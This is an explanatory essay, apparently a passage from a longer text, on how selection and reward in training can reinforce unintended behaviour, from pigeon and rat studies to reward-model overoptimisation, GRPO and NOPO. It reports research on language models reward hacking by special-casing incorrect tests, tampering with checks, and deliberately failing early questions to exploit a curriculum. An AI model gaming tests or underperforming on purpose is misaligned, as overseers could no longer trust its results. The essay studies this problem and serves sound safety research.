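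Baselines from outside the group can fail for other reasons. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that a network learning to plan routes through 100 points improved during a short warm-up, then got much worse once its usual baseline switched on. GRPO avoided this by comparing samples within each group.

To exploit an adaptive curriculum, a model would have to fail early questions to get easier ones later, and its training would have to reinforce the early failures. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learners do something like this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance but the learner acts as if it would not.

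In one test, a simple learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point but lowered its next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperated would average 0 per round, and one that always defected would average −0.5. Ordinary policy-gradient training that counted only the immediate reward led to defection, despite the higher average reward for cooperating.

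The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over time, so copying spread their behaviour. Cooperation spread more often with larger populations and more frequent copying.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without copying, although it too counted only immediate rewards. Because the learner usually repeated its last action, it mostly encountered cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which earned −0.5. It therefore estimated the two actions to be about equally good. So a learner can choose actions whose benefit is delayed without foresight, much as a pigeon can earn extra food by warming up.

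The researchers largely hid the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner received the benefits of another's cooperation. This remedy did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training changed users' interests more.

Like the ordinary policy-gradient learner, GRPO and the running baseline credit an answer only with its own reward, so a failure that makes later questions easier gets no credit for the later successes. Selecting between whole training runs could give that credit if engineers kept the runs with the highest success rates, each measured on its own adaptive curriculum. If they compared the runs on one fixed test instead, deliberate failure during training would bring no advantage.

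## Whether the highest-scoring response is the best one

A fixed test shows whether a model is improving only if its score reflects what engineers want from the model, and the scores used to select responses during training must reflect this too. A reward can also strengthen more than the property that earned it. When a rat gets food for a long lever press, the food can also reinforce whatever else the rat was doing at that moment, including how it stood and which paw it used.

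### Habits that food strengthens by accident

Skinner (1948), in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, gave hungry pigeons five seconds of food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Nearly every bird developed a habitual movement, typically repeating it five or six times between feedings. One bird kept turning counter-clockwise. Skinner argued that food strengthens whatever behaviour comes just before it, even if that behaviour didn't produce the food. A bird that happens to turn just before a feeding will turn more often afterwards, so it is more likely to be turning when the next feeding comes.

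Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did from moment to moment. Most of them came to peck shortly before food arrived, although accidents should have given different birds different habits. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe the rival explanation as stimulus substitution, in which an animal responds to a signal for food much as it would to the food itself. Here the signal would be the time since the last feeding.

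Unwanted behaviour also appears when food depends on what the animal does. Midgley, Lea and Kirby (1989) used a computer program to shape rats to drop ball bearings down a hole. Most rats learned the task, but they handled the balls far more than it required, even when this earned them less food. Accidental reinforcement can't easily explain the extra handling. Rats may instead tend to handle small objects when they expect to eat.

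A trainer can also measure the right movement exactly and still reward too much of it. *An experimental acquisition of maladaptive behavior by shaping* (1993) describes two rats that learned to jump onto a platform and stretch their noses down over its edge. Shaping led them to stretch so far that they lost their balance and fell. A percentile schedule for reach could do this automatically, because it keeps rewarding the longest reaches even after longer reaches stop being better.

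Language models can pick up accidental habits too, but large amounts of training data make this less likely. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers open with a compliment that has no effect on the score. Chance typically shifts that share by about 14 percentage points among ten winning answers, but by less than half a point among 10,000. A habit that tends to accompany good answers doesn't average out this way. If thorough answers are usually long, selecting for thoroughness also selects for length, and the model may learn to write long answers that aren't thorough.

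### What a noisy score does to the winner

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its true quality and a random error, both of which follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance of the score is then 2, and its standard deviation is 1.41. The best of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so its average value is 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50.

The winner is partly good and partly lucky. For an answer with a given score,

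expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When true quality and scoring error have equal variances, the expected quality is half the score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.25 above average, and the other 1.25 is error. Perfect scoring would have found an answer 1.77 above average, while the noisy score needs about 100 answers to reach that level. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overestimate with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

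The table shows what happens as N, the number of answers, grows. The last two columns add a scoring flaw that gives one answer in 1,000 an extremely high score even though its quality is only average.

| N | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Chance that a flawed score wins | True quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.23 |
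| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 6% | 1.55 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 23% | 1.55 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 64% | 0.82 |

With ordinary noise, choosing the best from more answers makes the winner's score more misleading but still improves true quality. With the rare flaw, true quality rises to a peak of about 1.6 somewhere between 100 and 200 answers, then falls. Testing only best-of-16 would barely reveal this problem.

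Selection also favours strategies with variable results. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often. Scores for the careful one average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for the erratic one average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If engineers keep every answer that scores above 2, they keep 2.3% of the careful answers and 10.6% of the erratic ones. They keep about one answer in 16 overall, and 82% of those come from the erratic strategy, even though its average score is lower.

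If the erratic answers really vary that much in quality, the top-scoring ones are good. But a model will give worse answers on average if it learns from them to use the erratic strategy more often without learning what made them good. If all the variation is scoring error, the top-scoring answers are no better than others from the same strategy, and selection lowers average quality from −0.25 to −0.41. GRPO tends to avoid this mistake because, unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it also counts the erratic strategy's low scores.

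### Pushing too hard on a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this problem with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its judgements and selected answers by the proxies' scores. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, a decline they called overoptimisation. This happened with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning needed to move further from the original policy to improve the answers or overoptimise by the same amount.

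Methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the results of such training with a formula from the earlier work:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, α and β are constants estimated from data, and R is quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, quality peaks when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. The formula describes the rise and fall but does not explain it, and a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

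Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the scores, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem therefore allows selection to help at every N, although they call the rise and fall inevitable. The pattern depends on how true quality varies with the proxy's score, especially among the highest-scoring answers.

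#### How much more data helps

More preference data makes stronger selection safe, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled the problem as choosing among answers whose qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chooser has seen M comparisons between pairs of answers, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the new policy's divergence from the original is at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

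σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit applies even with perfect information. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, which allows a gain of at most 1.92 standard deviations, and perfect scoring achieves 1.77. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. The chooser knows nothing about any others, so at best it picks the best relevant answer among those 2M.

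Aouad and colleagues then used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained much smaller proxies on those labels. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they tried many values of N and recorded the highest average gold score. This peak grew roughly with √log M. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the theoretical limit by only about 37%.

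The trend held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiment also used a reward model to judge true quality. It did not train the policy on the winners, so it measures the effect of selection but not what a model would learn from the selected responses.

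### What filtered answers can still teach

A model can learn unwanted behavior even from correctly filtered answers, because it learns from the whole answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test case. They told the model to pass every test, even if it had to write a special case for the incorrect one. It cheated this way in 28% of its answers.

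The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and inspected the data by hand, ending up with 146 examples. They trained the model on these answers with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in during training, cheating fell.

The answers included the model's reasoning, which the filter did not evaluate. The model mentioned test cases in half of this reasoning, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted an incorrect test in 20%. It sometimes considered cheating before writing an honest program. The instruction was removed for training, so the model learned to think about the tests this way without being told to. Gurung and colleagues also removed their list of approaches before training, but for a better purpose.

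Turner sees the result as evidence that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A reader of the post objected that training strengthens whatever makes the same text more likely, which may be a different computation. Several readers suggested training on the programs without the reasoning to see whether the reasoning was responsible, but the post reports no such test.

The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. For every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Training with the same prompt throughout reduced cheating, so the results don't show that ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning teaches it. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models cheat today.

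Real filters also make mistakes. In this experiment, an AI judge missed two or three cheating answers, between 1% and 2% of the data, which the researchers later found by hand. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study of models that could either solve arithmetic puzzles or tamper with the tests, reports that fine-tuning can teach cheating when as little as 1% of the examples contain it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a deliberate stress test that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

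### Better scores and milder selection

Engineers can reduce random error by scoring each answer several times. Averaging four independent scores cuts the error variance in the earlier example from 1 to 0.25, which raises the true quality of a best-of-16 winner from 1.25 to 1.58. Errors that all the scorers share don't average out, so if half of the error variance is shared, adding scorers can't raise the winner's quality above 1.44. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it.

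Milder selection gives extreme scores less influence. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to steer a language model as it writes. Strong steering raised the average reward, but GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the unsteered model's less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward lowered its average but improved GPT-4's ratings. With the tightest cap, stronger steering did not lead to a similar decline in those ratings.

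The earlier example shows why a cap can help. Suppose every score above 2 counts as 2, and ties are broken at random. Among 1,024 answers, about 80 ordinary ones reach the cap, so an answer with a flawed score wins only about 1.3% of the time instead of 64%. The winner's average quality is 1.30, compared with 0.82 without the cap. However, the cap also discards real differences between the best answers, and choosing the best of 128 answers without a cap would do better, with an average quality of 1.61.

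Khalaf and colleagues tested two other forms of milder selection. Soft best-of-N usually picks a high-scoring answer but sometimes picks a lower-scoring one, and a setting controls how strongly it favours high scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The researchers also built an algorithm that finds the setting that gives the highest true quality. The algorithm needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, so it can't replace reliable judgements.

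Another common safeguard is to limit how far the policy can move from the original model. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting the permitted divergence grow with log(pM), so that a reward model trained on little data has less influence. But a limit on average divergence can still let a rare flaw spread. Best-of-16 makes any answer at most 16 times as common, so it raises the share of flawed answers from 0.1% to 1.6%. A policy with the same divergence, 1.84 nats, could give flawed answers 36% of its probability if it changed little else. Reinforcement learning would first have to find the flaw, which may be one reason it overoptimised more slowly in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

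### Learning only from failures

Sometimes a failure is much better evidence than a pass. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents NOPO, a training method for such cases that lowers the probability of answers that fail and never directly rewards answers that pass.

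Two rules keep the penalties under control. Let r be an answer's current probability divided by its probability under a reference model. In the method's simplest form, the strength of the penalty is proportional to

2r / (1 + r)

This factor is 1 when an answer's probability hasn't changed and 0.18 when it has fallen to a tenth, so the method pushes down less on answers that have already become rare. It then multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed, which is 0.75 if 12 of 16 answers pass. If none pass, the multiplier is zero, because the group offers no better alternative. Chen and colleagues benefited from training on groups with no passing answers, but in Xu's comparisons on programming problems, this weighting did better than penalties without it.

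The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The programming benchmarks used a few public tests as the check. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, a program checked for broken rules. For OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics problems, a language model checked for errors.

| Benchmark | Passing answers that were wrong | Pass@16 before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
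| CodeContests | 21% | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 24% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| TACO | 65% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 73% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 79.4% |

NOPO did better than GRPO on every benchmark, but its lead did not grow with the share of passing answers that were wrong. The lead was largest on CodeContests, where passes were the most reliable. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preserving variety, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with failures, rather than from avoiding false passes.

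Results for different numbers of attempts support this explanation. On CodeContests, NOPO raised pass@512 from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%. But with a single attempt, GRPO solved 37.2% of the problems and NOPO 26.9%, barely more than the 25.0% before training. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's single-attempt score fell slightly below the original model's. Someone who needs one answer and can't check it would be better off with GRPO on both benchmarks, despite the false passes.

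Scott's results with rats suggest why GRPO could cope with wrong answers that pass the tests. About a quarter of the original model's CodeContests answers were correct. All of those passed the tests, as did about 9% of the wrong ones. Scott's formula gives a phi of 0.85 for these rates, and the rats learned almost as well at 0.8 as at 1. However, false passes could become more common during training if the model learns to pass the tests without solving the problem.

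NOPO has little to learn from when the check misses most failures. On OlympiadBench, the checking model caught only about one in eight of the four-billion-parameter model's wrong answers and one in 11 of the eight-billion-parameter model's. On the larger model, GRPO scored slightly higher than NOPO, with a pass@16 of 77.0% against 76.5%.
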